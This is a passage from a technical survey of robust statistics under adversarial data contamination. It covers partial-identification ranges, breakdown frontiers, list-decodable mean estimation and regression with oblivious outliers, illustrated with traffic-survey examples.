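Horowitz and Manski applied the method to published household incomes in the United States for 1989. The Census Bureau had not interviewed 4.5% of the 60,000 households in its sample and had incomplete incomes for about 8% of the people in the rest. It filled the gaps with estimates, which count as the attacker's contamination here, and published them together with the reported incomes. At most 12.1% of households could be affected. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. For households that answered in full, the contaminated-sampling formula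 gives a range of 44.8% to 58.6%. For all households in the sample, including those that might have answered quite differently from the Bureau's estimates, the corrupted-sampling formula gives 39.4% to 63.6%. The range for median income is $25,482 to $33,026 under the first formula and $21,954 to $37,273 under the second, so contamination of about 12% can leave a range of over $15,000 on a median of around $30,000.

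### Acting on a range

A city deciding whether to extend its traffic scheme cannot act directly on a range of "between 30% and 100%". The decision is easy if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. Suppose the gain from extending the scheme to a district is the honest "yes" rate minus 50 percentage points. Under contaminated sampling, that rate is at least 75%, so the city should extend the scheme everywhere, even though an attacker may have written most of the answers.

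Under corrupted sampling the gain could be anything from −20 to +50 points. Manski's line of work recommends choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret means the shortfall from what the city would have gained had it known the truth. Let a be the fraction of districts that get the scheme, L the lowest possible gain and U the highest. If the true gain is U, the city loses U(1 − a) by holding back. If it is L, which is negative, the city loses −La by going ahead. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

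a = U/(U − L).

*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) builds on this rule, which it credits to Manski. For the city, a is 50/70, or about 71% of districts. The worst-case regret is then 14.3 points, compared with 20 if the city extends the scheme everywhere and 50 if it extends it nowhere. If the decision is all or nothing, a becomes the probability of extending the scheme everywhere.

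This rule keeps the worst-case regret at or below 25 points whatever the attacker writes. The city would face a worst-case regret of 25 points if it ignored the survey and extended the scheme to half of the districts. The recommendation depends on the criterion, since a city that cared only about its worst possible outcome would do nothing whenever the range included a loss.

With limited data, the city also faces sampling error. In the simplest model that Montiel Olea and colleagues discuss, the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the true effect may differ from the quantity being estimated by up to k in either direction. If k is no more than about 1.25σ, the best rule is to ignore the ambiguity and act on the sign of the estimate. If k is larger, it is better to spread the risk by treating only a fraction of the population, unless the estimate is far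 from zero.

They apply their theory to randomized trials with contaminated outcomes, where the problem is easier because the decision maker can see which outcomes are contaminated. If 10% of outcomes in one arm and 20% in the other are unusable, the range for the treatment effect extends 15 percentage points on either side of its midpoint. If an attacker had instead overwritten the same shares undetectably, the corrupted-sampling formula would give up to 30 points on either side. Their main result also requires known contamination rates. When the rates are unknown, the hardest case is that every outcome is contaminated, and they have to modify the theory to handle it.

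### How much contamination a conclusion survives

The city can also calculate how large the attacker's share would have to be to overturn a given conclusion, such as that more than half of honest drivers say "yes". Under contaminated sampling, this conclusion holds as long as (0.9 − ε)/(1 − ε) is above one half, which means ε is below 80%. If honest drivers were evenly split, an attacker would need to write at least 80% of the answers to produce 90% "yes". Under corrupted sampling, the conclusion fails at 40%. In general, the conclusion that the honest rate exceeds c holds for any share below (q − c)/(1 − c) under contaminated sampling and below q − c under corrupted sampling. If only 55% of the answers had been "yes", the limits for the majority conclusion would be 10% and 5%.

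Horowitz and Manski first formalized this idea as the identification breakdown point, the largest share of errors at which neither end of the range has reached its logical limit. For an observed "yes" rate of q, it is the smaller of q and 1 − q. This is a strict standard. With 90% "yes" answers, the upper end reaches 100% once ε is 10%, though the lower end is still informative until ε reaches 90%. Unlike an estimator's breakdown point, the identification breakdown point depends on the observed data.

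Masten and Poirier (2019) extend the idea to several assumptions at once in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. The researcher fixes a conclusion and finds the weakest combinations of assumptions that still support it. These combinations form the breakdown frontier. For the traffic survey, one assumption could limit the attacker's share and another could limit how much the silenced drivers differed from the rest. If nothing is known about the silenced drivers, the conclusion that most honest drivers say "yes" holds for an attacker's share of up to 40%, which gives one point on the frontier. Two more points come from assuming that the silenced drivers were at least half as likely to say "yes" as the others, which raises the limit to 63%, or at least equally likely, which raises it to 80%.

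Unlike the honest rate, the frontier depends only on the distribution of the observed data, so it is identifiable, and the researcher can estimate it and attach a confidence band. *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) does this for another kind of study, resampling the data because the usual standard errors do not apply.

Masten and Poirier's own example, which has no attacker, concerns 448 men in northern Uganda, some of whom an armed group had abducted as children. The analysis assumes that abduction was as good as random among people of similar age and household size. Under this assumption, escaping abduction raised earnings on average. But even the weaker conclusion that the average effect was not negative no longer holds if the probability of abduction could differ by more than about 4 percentage points from what age and household size predict. To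 judge whether 4 points is a lot, they checked how much the predictions changed when they left out either characteristic. Leaving out age changed them by up to 6 points, so they judged the conclusion fragile. They add that distinguishing large departures from small ones is an old problem on which much work remains.

### Where the bound on ε comes from

The main objection to reporting a range is that, unlike a median or a trimmed mean, it doesn't look like a result. A range such as "between 75% and 100%, if the attacker wrote at most 60%" seems to depend on a number the researcher made up.

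Horowitz and Manski replied that robust estimation also needs an upper bound on the share of errors. Methods designed for small errors make sense only if the share of errors is small, and an estimator's breakdown point is useful only to someone who knows whether the share is below it. Without an upper bound, the researcher, like the learner with the median of 30 minutes, can't tell how accurate the estimate is. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski made the broader point that data alone are never enough for inference.

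This reply is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't say how to put a number on the attacker's share. In the income example, the 12.1% came from Census Bureau records of who had failed to answer. A learner has no such records of which answers an attacker wrote. Breakdown points help somewhat, because it may be easier to judge whether anyone could have written 80% of a survey than to say how much of it someone did write, but that judgement still requires information from outside the survey.

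The data can give a lower bound on ε if the learner knows something about honest reports. Suppose honest journey times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the observed reports are an even mixture of two such curves centred on 30 and 60. No single such curve can account for more than about 51% of the data, so the attacker's share is at least about 49%. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) uses a similar idea for a different class of models. Its "falsification point" is the smallest relaxation of the assumptions that the data do not refute.

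An upper bound is another matter. Let ε₀ be the smallest share that fits the data, so that the observed distribution is (1 − ε₀)P + ε₀R for some honest process P and some attacker's distribution R. For any larger ε below 1, the same distribution equals

(1 − ε)P + [(ε − ε₀)P + ε₀R].

The bracket describes an attacker who writes a share ε of the data and uses part of it to copy honest reports, so the data are compatible with every share from ε₀ up to 1. A range calculated at ε₀ would be the most optimistic one the data permit, and an attacker who wants to be believed has an incentive to keep ε₀ low.

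Without any assumption about honest reports, even the lower bound disappears. Horowitz and Manski note that an honest process could always have produced the observed distribution, so the data can never refute the hypothesis that there are no errors.

### Estimating the share from a clean sample

A learner who has a separate sample of honest reports can try to measure the attacker's share by comparing that sample with the full data. Statisticians call this mixture proportion estimation. The learner estimates the honest process P from the clean sample and the mixture Q from the full data, and tries to find what fraction of Q comes from P.

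Suppose half of honest journeys take under 30 minutes, but only 20% of all reported journeys do. If a share α of the reports is honest, short honest journeys make up α/2 of the data. This cannot exceed 20%, so α is at most 40% and the attacker's share is at least 60%. The learner can repeat this calculation for every event A and keep the lowest ratio Q(A)/P(A), which is the largest honest share consistent with the data.

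The true honest share may be smaller. If the attacker wrote half of the short reports, honest drivers' short reports make up only 10% of the data, and the honest share is 20%. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) states the condition that rules this out. The unknown component must be irreducible with respect to the known one, meaning that it is not itself a mixture containing a positive share of the known component. The lowest ratio then equals the honest share, so the honest share is identifiable.

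In the original problem, the unknown component consists of novel cases that differ from the normal ones, and irreducibility can be a reasonable assumption. For an attacker, it means that no part of what he writes follows the honest distribution. He can violate this assumption by copying honest reports. The method will count the copies as honest, so it gives only a lower bound on his share.

Even when the condition holds, the data needed to find the honest share may be rare. Suppose half the reported times are honest and centred on 30 minutes, and half are hostile and centred on 35, both with a standard deviation of 10. The hostile distribution contains no copy of the honest one, because the ratio of hostile to honest density falls towards zero as journeys get shorter. But even at three standard deviations below the honest mean, the comparison puts the honest share near 60% instead of 50%,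 and only about one honest report in 740 falls that low.

### Robust estimators that do not need ε

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) seems at first to remove the problem. It starts from any method that takes a guess β at the attacker's share and guarantees an error of at most f(β) whenever the true share is no larger than β. The guarantee is loose if β is much higher than the true share, and does not hold if β is lower.

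Their solution is to run the method with many guesses and compare the answers. Suppose the results for the average journey are as follows.

| Guess β | Estimate and guaranteed error (minutes) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31 ± 10 | 21 to 41 |
| 20% | 33 ± 3 | 30 to 36 |
| 10% | 36.5 ± 1.5 | 35 to 38 |
| 5% | 45 ± 0.7 | 44.3 to 45.7 |

The learner starts from the highest guess and goes down the list for as long as all the intervals so far share a point. Here the first three share the range from 35 to 36, and the fourth does not overlap it. The learner answers with any value in that range, such as 35.5.

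The proof is short. The truth lies in every interval whose guess is at least the true share ε, so those intervals have a point in common and the learner cannot stop before reaching ε. His answer and the truth therefore both lie in the interval for ε. Each is within f(ε) of that interval's centre, so they are within 2f(ε) of each other. Jain and colleagues prove that no way of combining the answers can guarantee a factor below 2. They also give a version that needs only the distances between pairs of estimates, but its factor is 3. Since the learner cannot try every possible share, he uses guesses that shrink by a constant ratio, such as 1.1, which slightly increases the error.

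The learner gets nearly the accuracy he would have had if he had known ε, but he doesn't find out what that accuracy is. In the example, his error is at most 3 minutes if the attacker wrote 10% of the reports, and at most 20 minutes if the attacker wrote 40%. He can infer from the disagreement at 5% that the share is above 5%, but the table doesn't rule out 40%.

The method also needs an honest majority. The proof requires at least one guess that is as large as the attacker's true share and still carries a valid guarantee. Jain and colleagues assume that the true share is below the method's breakdown point, which they put below one half for every algorithm because accurate estimation is impossible beyond that. If the attacker wrote 70% of the reports, all four intervals could overlap around a value he chose.

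The trick also fails with Horowitz and Manski's ranges, even though they remain valid for a hostile majority. In the traffic survey, the range for every possible ε contains the observed rate of 90%, so the ranges always overlap. Comparing them would therefore lead the learner to ε = 0 and the conclusion that every answer was honest.

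## Reporting a short list of answers when most data are hostile

A range of possible answers can contain many values that do not fit the data. If reports cluster around 30 and 600 minutes, a learner who knows the shape of the distribution of honest reports would do better to report "30 or 600" than the whole range from 30 to 600.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) made this into a general approach to data with a hostile majority. It showed that a learner can still narrow the possible answers to a small set if the honest data have known structure, which challenged the common claim that learning is impossible when most of the data are untrusted. When the honest share is α, a list of roughly 1/α answers will contain one close to the truth, though the guarantee becomes looser as α falls.

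A problem is (m, r) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers with a guarantee that at least one is within r of the truth. The learner receives n data points, of which αn are independent draws from the honest process P and the rest can be anything. The attacker may read the honest points before choosing the rest, but cannot delete any honest points.

The term "list decoding" comes from coding theory, where a sender adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. Let R be the fraction of the transmitted symbols that the message itself would need. If the receiver may answer with a list of L possible messages instead of one, the code can tolerate errors in at most a fraction (1 − R)L/(L + 1) of the symbols. With R = 0.1, the limit is 45% for a single answer and 81% for a list of nine. As the list gets longer, the limit approaches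 1 − R. *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (2026) notes that several families of codes come close to 1 − R, and so tolerate almost twice as many errors as any code can when the receiver must give a single answer.

Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea into learning theory in 2008, in work on clustering. According to Charikar and colleagues, the 2008 results allowed only a small share of the data to be hostile, of order 1/k for k clusters, and the length of the list typically grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

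### Five equally good answers

Suppose α is 0.2 and the learner has 1,000 reports. The 200 honest ones follow a bell curve centred on 30 minutes. The attacker writes the other 800 as four groups of 200, each with the same spread as the honest group, centred on 150, 270, 390 and 510 minutes.

The swap argument now covers five possible worlds, one for each group. An answer can be less than 60 minutes from only one of the five centres, so a list of four answers must miss at least one centre by 60 minutes or more. Even if the four are chosen at random, the list fails with probability at least 1/5 in at least one of the five worlds. In general, the attacker can make about 1/α such worlds possible, so a guarantee requires a list of about that length. An attacker who controls 99% of the data, for example, can create 99 false groups, and the learner then needs a list of 100.

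### Why a short list is enough

Charikar and colleagues explain why the attacker gains little by spreading his reports more cleverly. Hostile points that resemble the honest ones can bias the result only slightly, and the learner can separate those that pull hard on the result into their own cluster, because they have to look quite different from the honest ones.

A count of the possible centres makes this precise. A centre can be the honest one only if the data leave room for it, meaning that at every point the density of the data is at least α times the height of the bell curve around that centre. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, call such a centre α-consistent. To fit several candidates at once, the data must cover the outline of all their curves, each scaled down to α. For L curves of equal width in a row, with a total variation distance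 of δ between neighbours, the outline has an area of α(1 + (L − 1)δ). This area cannot exceed 1, so

L ≤ 1 + (1 − α)/(αδ).

| Distance between neighbouring candidates | Most candidates, α = 0.2 | Most candidates, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 11 | 24 |
| 2 minutes | 51 | 113 |

With unlimited data, the learner could build his list greedily, adding any candidate that is at least 30 minutes from every answer already on it, until no such candidate remains. If α is 0.2, the list will have at most five answers, and the truth must be less than 30 minutes from one of them, whatever the attacker wrote.

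The same reasoning works when each report contains many numbers, such as the times on 100 different routes. The average is then a point in 100-dimensional space, and the error is the straight-line distance from it. Chen and colleagues give a short proof, based on earlier work. Suppose there were 4/α candidates, with every pair at least 10√(log(1/α)) standard deviations apart. (All logarithms here are natural.) Assign each point in space to the candidate whose bell curve is highest there. Because the candidates are far apart, at least half of each curve lies in its own region, so each region holds at least α/2 of the data. Together, the 4/α regions would hold at least 4/α × α/2 = 2 times the data, which is impossible. A list of fewer than 4/α answers is therefore enough for an error of order √(log(1/α)), in any number of dimensions. The constants are loose. For α = 0.2, the proof allows 19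 answers and an error of 127 minutes.

### The multifilter, step by step

Checking every possible centre is feasible on a line but not in 100 dimensions. Charikar and colleagues found the first efficient method, which solves a large optimisation problem, identifies the points that make the solution poor and removes them. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) introduced a more direct method, the multifilter. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a simple version for bell-shaped honest data.

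The algorithm starts with the whole dataset and finds the direction in which the points vary most. In the example with 100 routes, this might be a contrast between slow times in the north and fast times in the south. Finding this direction is a standard calculation, even in many dimensions.

If the variance is small in every direction, the algorithm stops and returns the average. This is safe if the set still contains at least half of the honest points. Suppose the mean of those remaining honest points is a distance t from the overall mean. They make up at least α/2 of the set, so they contribute at least (α/2)t² to the variance along the line between the two means. If the variance is at most V, then t is at most √(2V/α). With α = 0.2 and V = 100 (a standard deviation of 10 minutes), t is at most about 32 minutes.

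If the variance is large in some direction, the algorithm projects the points onto that direction and does one of two things:

- **Removal.** If all but a fraction α/10 of the points lie within some interval, the true centre almost certainly lies there too, because a sizeable share of the honest points falls on either side of it. Points far outside the interval are almost certainly hostile. If they account for most of the variance, the algorithm removes points in such a way that nearly all the losses are hostile.
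- **Splitting.** Otherwise, the algorithm chooses a cut and makes two overlapping subsets. One contains everything above a line somewhat below the cut, and the other contains everything below a line somewhat above it. If the true centre is above the cut, the first subset keeps nearly all the honest points. If it is below, the second does.

The algorithm then treats each resulting set the same way. It keeps both sides of a cut, so it does not have to determine which side the truth is on.

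Splitting could produce an enormous number of sets, so the algorithm splits a set only when the squares of the two new sizes sum to at most the square of the old one. It can split 1,000 points into overlapping sets of 700 and 600, since 490,000 + 360,000 is less than 1,000,000, but not into sets of 800 and 700. The squares of all the sizes therefore never sum to more than n². At the end, the algorithm discards sets with fewer than αn/2 points, which leaves at most 4/α² sets. A final step merges similar answers and shortens the list to order 1/α. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the variance is large enough, removal or splitting is always possible.

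Suppose that, in the earlier example of five groups of journey times, ten of the reports near 510 minutes are changed to one week. These ten make the variance very large. The other 990 reports lie between about 0 and 540 minutes, so the algorithm removes the ten. The variance is still large, so the algorithm splits the remaining reports at 210 minutes, with an overlap of 30 minutes on each side. (The proof needs the published overlap of 10√(log(1/α)) standard deviations, about 127 minutes here, but using it would obscure the example.) One subset has the 400 reports from the two lower groups, and the other has the 590 from the three upper groups. Further splits leave four sets of 200 reports and one of 190. Each has a standard deviation of about 10 minutes, so the algorithm returns their averages, which are close to 30, 150, 270, 390 and 510. The list includes the answer of 30 minutes, although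 the algorithm never identified the honest group.

Later algorithms are much faster. The algorithm in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) first finds a space of about 1/α dimensions that contains most of the difference between the true mean and the overall average, then looks for clusters only there. For n points in d dimensions, it takes about nd/α time, ignoring logarithmic factors, plus a term of order 1/α⁶. A variant avoids the extra term but has a slightly larger error. The fastest known method for finding 1/α well-separated groups with no attacker also takes about nd/α time.

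### How far off the best answer can be

The smallest possible error depends on what the learner knows about the honest data. If the learner knows only that their standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the best error is of order σ/√α. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no method whose list length depends only on α can improve on this rate. If the honest data also have bounded k-th moments, for an even number k, the best rate is α^(−1/k). (The k-th moment is the average of the k-th power of the distance from the mean, so it gives extreme values more weight as k rises.) If the honest data follow a bell curve, the best rate is √(log(1/α)), provided the list is no longer than some fixed power of 1/α.

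| Honest share α | Bounded variance: 1/√α | Bounded fourth moment: α^(−1/4) | Bell curve: √(log(1/α)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

The figures leave out constant factors, so they show how fast each error grows and not its actual size.

The error grows as the honest share shrinks, because a smaller group of points can lie further out in the tail of the data. In a dataset with a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of points can average almost 10 above the mean if the data can have any shape, but only 2.7 if they follow a bell curve. The learner cannot tell whether these points are an ordinary tail or all of the honest data.

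This can happen in many directions at once. Suppose each report lists delays on 100 roads. On each road, independently of the others, 20% of the reports give a delay of 25 minutes and the rest give none, so the standard deviation is 10 minutes. The honest fifth of the data could be the reports with a delay on road 1, those with a delay on road 2, or those with a delay on any other road. The averages of any two of these groups differ by 20 minutes on each of two roads, a straight-line distance of 28 minutes, so no answer can be within 14 minutes of both. A list that guarantees an error below 14 minutes therefore needs 100 answers, and with 1,000 roads it would need 1,000. If the learner knew that honest delays follow a bell curve, he could reject all these candidates.

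Using that knowledge in a fast algorithm is harder, because variance is not very sensitive to small groups. If 1% of the data sit ten standard deviations from the rest, they only double the variance in that direction, but they raise the fourth moment from 3, its value for a standard bell curve, to over 100. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore built multifilters from polynomials of higher degree. With degree k, their error is about α^(−1/(2k)), and the running time grows roughly as d^k, where d is the number of dimensions. They also proved that a broad class of algorithms, which use only approximate averages of the data, would need either extremely accurate averages or exponentially many of them to do much better. A later algorithm that Chen and colleagues use as a first step achieves an error of the optimal order, √(log(1/α)), but the amount of data it needs grows as d raised to a multiple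 of log(1/α).

These algorithms rely on special properties of bell curves. When the learner knows only that the q-th moment is bounded in every direction, no fast method is known for finding the direction in which it is largest, or even for getting close. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) improved the best known approximation, which gives a list-decoding error of order d^(1/4 − 1/(2q))/α^(2/q). This is better than the older 1/√α only when q is at least 6 and the honest share α is very small. For q = 6, α has to be below about 1/d, or 1% of the data in 100 dimensions. Unlike the theoretical optimum, the new error grows with the number of dimensions.

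### Clustering without knowing the other clusters

The attacker's best strategy is to arrange his data in convincing clusters, and ordinary data from several populations look the same. Suppose a dataset mixes k groups of equal size. The learner can treat any one group as the honest data and the other k − 1 as the attack. The guarantee holds for every choice, so a single list for α = 1/k must contain an answer close to the centre of each group. If the groups are much further apart than the error in these answers, the learner can recover the groups by assigning each point to its nearest answer.

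Ignoring what is known about the other groups does surprisingly little harm. Charikar and colleagues' method separates the groups when their centres are about σ√k apart, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best efficient clustering methods of the time, which assumed that nearly all the data came from well-behaved groups. For bell-shaped groups, Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the required distance to k raised to any small positive power. The best earlier result for an efficient method, about k^(1/4), dated from 2002.

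The technique is still used for this purpose. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) deals with mixtures of two kinds of component. It treats samples from one kind as corruption while estimating the centres of the other, and needs a list because the number of components of each kind is unknown.

### Longer lists with smaller errors

With lists of about 1/α answers, even the best answer may be more than a standard deviation from the truth. Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could contain a much more accurate answer. It can for a single journey time, where the table of candidates shows that 51 answers are enough for an error below 2 minutes when α is 0.2. In many dimensions, nobody had known whether a list could achieve this without getting longer as the number of dimensions grew.

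They proved that one does, for honest data with a bell-shaped distribution of known width. To include an answer within r standard deviations of the truth, a list of

L = exp(C log²(1/α)/r²)

answers is enough, where C is a constant. They also proved a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so the formula is essentially the best possible for data with many dimensions.

The proof refines the argument about regions. Take l candidates at least r apart, and let qᵢ be the probability that the bell curve around candidate i gives to its own region. At least a fraction αqᵢ of the data must lie there, so the qᵢ cannot add up to more than 1/α. If l were too large, they would exceed this limit. To show this, Chen and colleagues compare the regions with l wedges that divide up a single bell curve, so that the wedges' probabilities pᵢ add up to 1. Each region, moved to the centre of that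 curve, contains the corresponding wedge and a border of width r/2 around it. When r is at most 1, adding the border multiplies the wedge's probability by at least about exp(cr√(log(1/pᵢ))), where c is another constant. If every pᵢ is 1/l, the qᵢ add up to at least exp(cr√(log l)). This exceeds 1/α once log l is larger than log²(1/α)/(c²r²), which gives the formula. Most of the work in the full proof is handling wedges of unequal probability.

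Halving the error raises the length of the list to its fourth power. With C = 1 and α = 0.2, the list would have about 13 answers for an error of one standard deviation, 32,000 for half a standard deviation, and 10¹¹² for a tenth.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm. It first uses high moments to find a low-dimensional space that nearly contains the true centre, then searches that space exhaustively for centres around which a fraction α of the data looks like a bell curve. The amount of data it needs includes a term exponential in L, and its running time includes a term doubly exponential in log²(1/α)/r², apart from logarithmic factors. They describe the algorithm as fully polynomial when α and r are constants, for example with an error of 0.01. The running time does grow polynomially with the number of dimensions, but at an error of 0.01 the constants are far too large for any computer.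 The result settles how long an accurate list has to be, but the algorithm is practical only for fairly large errors.

### Which answer is true

A list of possible answers does not identify the true one. If someone asks how long a journey takes and hears "30, 150, 270, 390 or 510 minutes", the question is still open, and returning a single number would only hide that. Choosing the largest group of reports would not settle it, because the attacker could split his 800 reports into three groups of about 267, each larger than the honest group of 200.

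The city can still act on a list as it would on a range. If every answer, with its margin of error, favours the same decision, the city makes that decision; otherwise it applies the regret rule. The learner can also test the few answers on the list against other evidence, and even a few verified reports may be enough to choose between them.

The list may also be shorter than the worst case. If the attacker spreads his 800 reports evenly between 0 and 800 minutes, their density is only about an eighth of what a false centre would need. Only centres near 30 minutes then fit, so the learner has a nearly unique answer even though 80% of the data are hostile.

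List-decodable learning assumes, instead of an honest majority, that honest data are concentrated in a known way and that the learner knows a lower bound on the honest share. A bound that is too low makes the list longer than necessary and its error guarantee weaker. If the bound exceeds the true share, the list may contain no answer close to the truth. For example, a learner who believed that half of the 1,000 reports were honest would have the multifilter discard every set with fewer than 250 reports, including the honest one.

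A mistake about the shape of honest data can be just as damaging. Suppose half of the honest drivers need about 20 minutes on a motorway, and the other half need about 80 on an old road. The honest average is 50 minutes, but hardly any honest report is near it. Each honest group makes up only 10% of the data, so a learner who expects one bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes would find four false groups of 20% each more credible. He could raise his bound on the standard deviation to 32 minutes to allow for both roads, but σ/√α would then be about 71 minutes, which is more than the average he is trying to estimate.

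## Large attackers with limited knowledge or limited methods

The attackers so far could write any data they wanted, and they needed that freedom to create the false groups that defeated the learner. Other research limits what the attacker knows or how he can lie, rather than the share of the data he corrupts. In one such model, the learner's error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, even if 99% of the outcomes are corrupt.

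### Errors chosen without knowing the inputs

Suppose a city knows how long a route of average length takes, and wants to know how many minutes each extra kilometre adds. Each report gives a distance x, in kilometres above or below the average, and a time y, in minutes above or below the time for the average route. The reports follow

y = βx + η,

where β is the true slope, say 2 minutes per kilometre, and η is an error. In an honest report, η is at most one minute in either direction. In a corrupted report it can be any number, but the attacker has to choose it without knowing x.

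d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, studied this model with d inputs instead of one. They call the corruption oblivious because it takes no account of the inputs. For inputs that follow a bell curve, they proved that an efficient method has a squared error of order d/(α²n), where α is the honest share and n the number of reports. The learner does not need to know α. The error therefore goes to zero if n grows faster than d/α², even if α itself is shrinking towards zero.

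| Honest share α | Reports needed for 10 inputs (d/α²) | Honest reports among them (d/α) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

The figures leave out a constant factor. As the honest share falls, the learner needs more reports in total and more honest reports, because the honest ones have to outweigh the random fluctuations of all the others.

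No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If every error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/α minutes, about a fraction α of the errors fall within one minute of zero, so the data satisfy the model. Averaging cannot reduce noise that wide below a squared error of order d/(α²n). If α is no larger than √(d/n), no method's error shrinks to zero.

The swap argument fails here because the attacker does not know the distances. To make a slope of 2 look like a slope of 5, he would have to add 3 minutes for every extra kilometre. d'Orsi and colleagues note that if he did know the distances, a unique answer would again require him to control less than half of the data.

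### A slope from 10% honest reports

Suppose the city has 10,000 reports, whose distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one kilometre. The attacker adds 10,000 minutes to the time in 9,000 of them. The slope estimated by ordinary least squares would typically be off by about 95 minutes per kilometre.

A simplified version of an algorithm by d'Orsi and colleagues does much better. The learner drops the reports within half a kilometre of the average distance and divides y by x in each of the remaining 6,170 or so. Each ratio equals 2 + η/x. The 617 or so honest ratios all lie between 0 and 4. The 5,553 corrupted ratios are in the thousands in magnitude, positive when the route is longer than average and negative when it is shorter. About half of them therefore lie far above the honest ratios and half far below, so the median of all the ratios falls among the honest ones.

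Each half is typically about 37 reports above or below an even split, which moves the median about 37 places from the middle of the honest ratios. If honest errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 minute, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11 minutes per kilometre, compared with about 0.011 with no corruption. Corrupting 90% of the reports thus makes the error ten times larger, and the city would need 100 times as many reports to compensate. Bigger lies would not increase the error further.

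With several inputs, the learner can get the same protection by choosing a suitable loss function. Least squares penalises the square of each residual, the gap between the reported time and the time the fitted line predicts. Each report pulls on the line in proportion to its residual, so one enormous lie can outweigh all the other reports. If the penalty is the absolute value of the residual, reports whose inputs are equally far from the average pull equally hard, however large their residuals. The Huber loss is a compromise that squares small residuals and grows linearly beyond a threshold.

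At the true slope, each residual is just η. Since η has nothing to do with x, and x is as often positive as negative, the pulls cancel except for a chance remainder of order √(d/n). If the line moves away from the truth by a small amount u, the honest reports pull it back with a strength of about αu. A corrupted report with a huge residual already pulls as hard as it can, so its pull does not change. The line settles where the two are equal, at

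u ≈ √(d/n)/α = √(d/(α²n)).

The proof for the Huber loss follows these steps, and most of it shows that the honest reports pull the line back from every direction. Earlier researchers could show this only when the line was very close to the true one, and their analysis needed about d²/α² reports.

A year earlier, *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar result with a faster method, which fits a line, discards the reports with large residuals, and repeats. Suggala and colleagues found that a fixed cut-off can leave the method stuck on a wrong line when most reports are corrupt, so they let the cut-off adapt and added some randomness. Their proof requires an honest share of at least order 1/log log n. Ignoring constants, that is about 38% for a million reports, while √(d/n) with ten inputs is about 0.3%.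 *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) extended the approach to finding the main directions of variation in noisy data and to regressions where only a few of many inputs matter.

### Slopes but not levels

None of this helps the city estimate the average journey time. A mean is the coefficient of an input that equals 1 in every report, so an attacker can guess that input without seeing it. If he adds ten minutes to 90% of the reports, the extra time looks like part of the journey. d'Orsi and colleagues prove that with such an input, the learner can recover the coefficient only if the errors have a median of zero, a condition that an attacker who wants to exaggerate delays will not satisfy.

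The inputs also have to be spread across many reports. If only five reports concern a toll bridge and 90% of all reports are corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt is 59%, and the learner then knows nothing about the bridge. D'Orsi and colleagues exclude this case in their general theorem by requiring that no combination of inputs depend mainly on a few reports.

### Outliers with honest noise

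A different restriction does help with levels. Suppose an honest report is 30 minutes plus a random traffic delay, which may be negative. The attacker chooses a centre for each hostile report, such as 45 or 300 minutes, but the random delay added to it comes from the same distribution as in the honest reports. Statisticians call this mean-shift contamination.

The learner then sees the distribution of the centres, blurred by the noise. If he knows the distribution of the noise and has unlimited data, he can usually remove the blur by deconvolution. The result has a spike at 30 with a weight of at least 1 − ε. If the attacker's share ε is below one half, no other spike can be as heavy, so the learner can identify the true centre exactly.

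To make centres of 30 and 31.3 minutes look alike, the Huber attacker had to place all his reports on the opposite side of the midpoint from the true centre. Under mean-shift contamination he cannot, because the noise scatters some of his reports back across the midpoint wherever he centres them.

The method fails when the attacker's share reaches one half, because he can put all his centres at 60. This gives two spikes of equal weight, and the swap argument applies again. With a larger share he can make several spikes, but at most 1/α spikes can weigh α or more. With unlimited data, the learner could therefore produce a list of at most 1/α answers, one of them exactly right, whereas the lists in the general problem are only approximate. If the attacker scatters his centres so that no two coincide, the honest spike is the only one, however large his share.

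Getting close to this exactness takes a great deal of data. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, credit Kotekal and Gao with the exact rate for a single bell-shaped quantity. When the attacker's share is fixed below one half, reducing the error to t standard deviations takes a number of reports that grows as 2 to the power of a constant over t². If 1,000 reports were enough for some accuracy, halving the error would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. For reports with many dimensions, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first algorithm that needs close to the minimum amount of data and runs in time polynomial in that amount. It works without being given the attacker's share.

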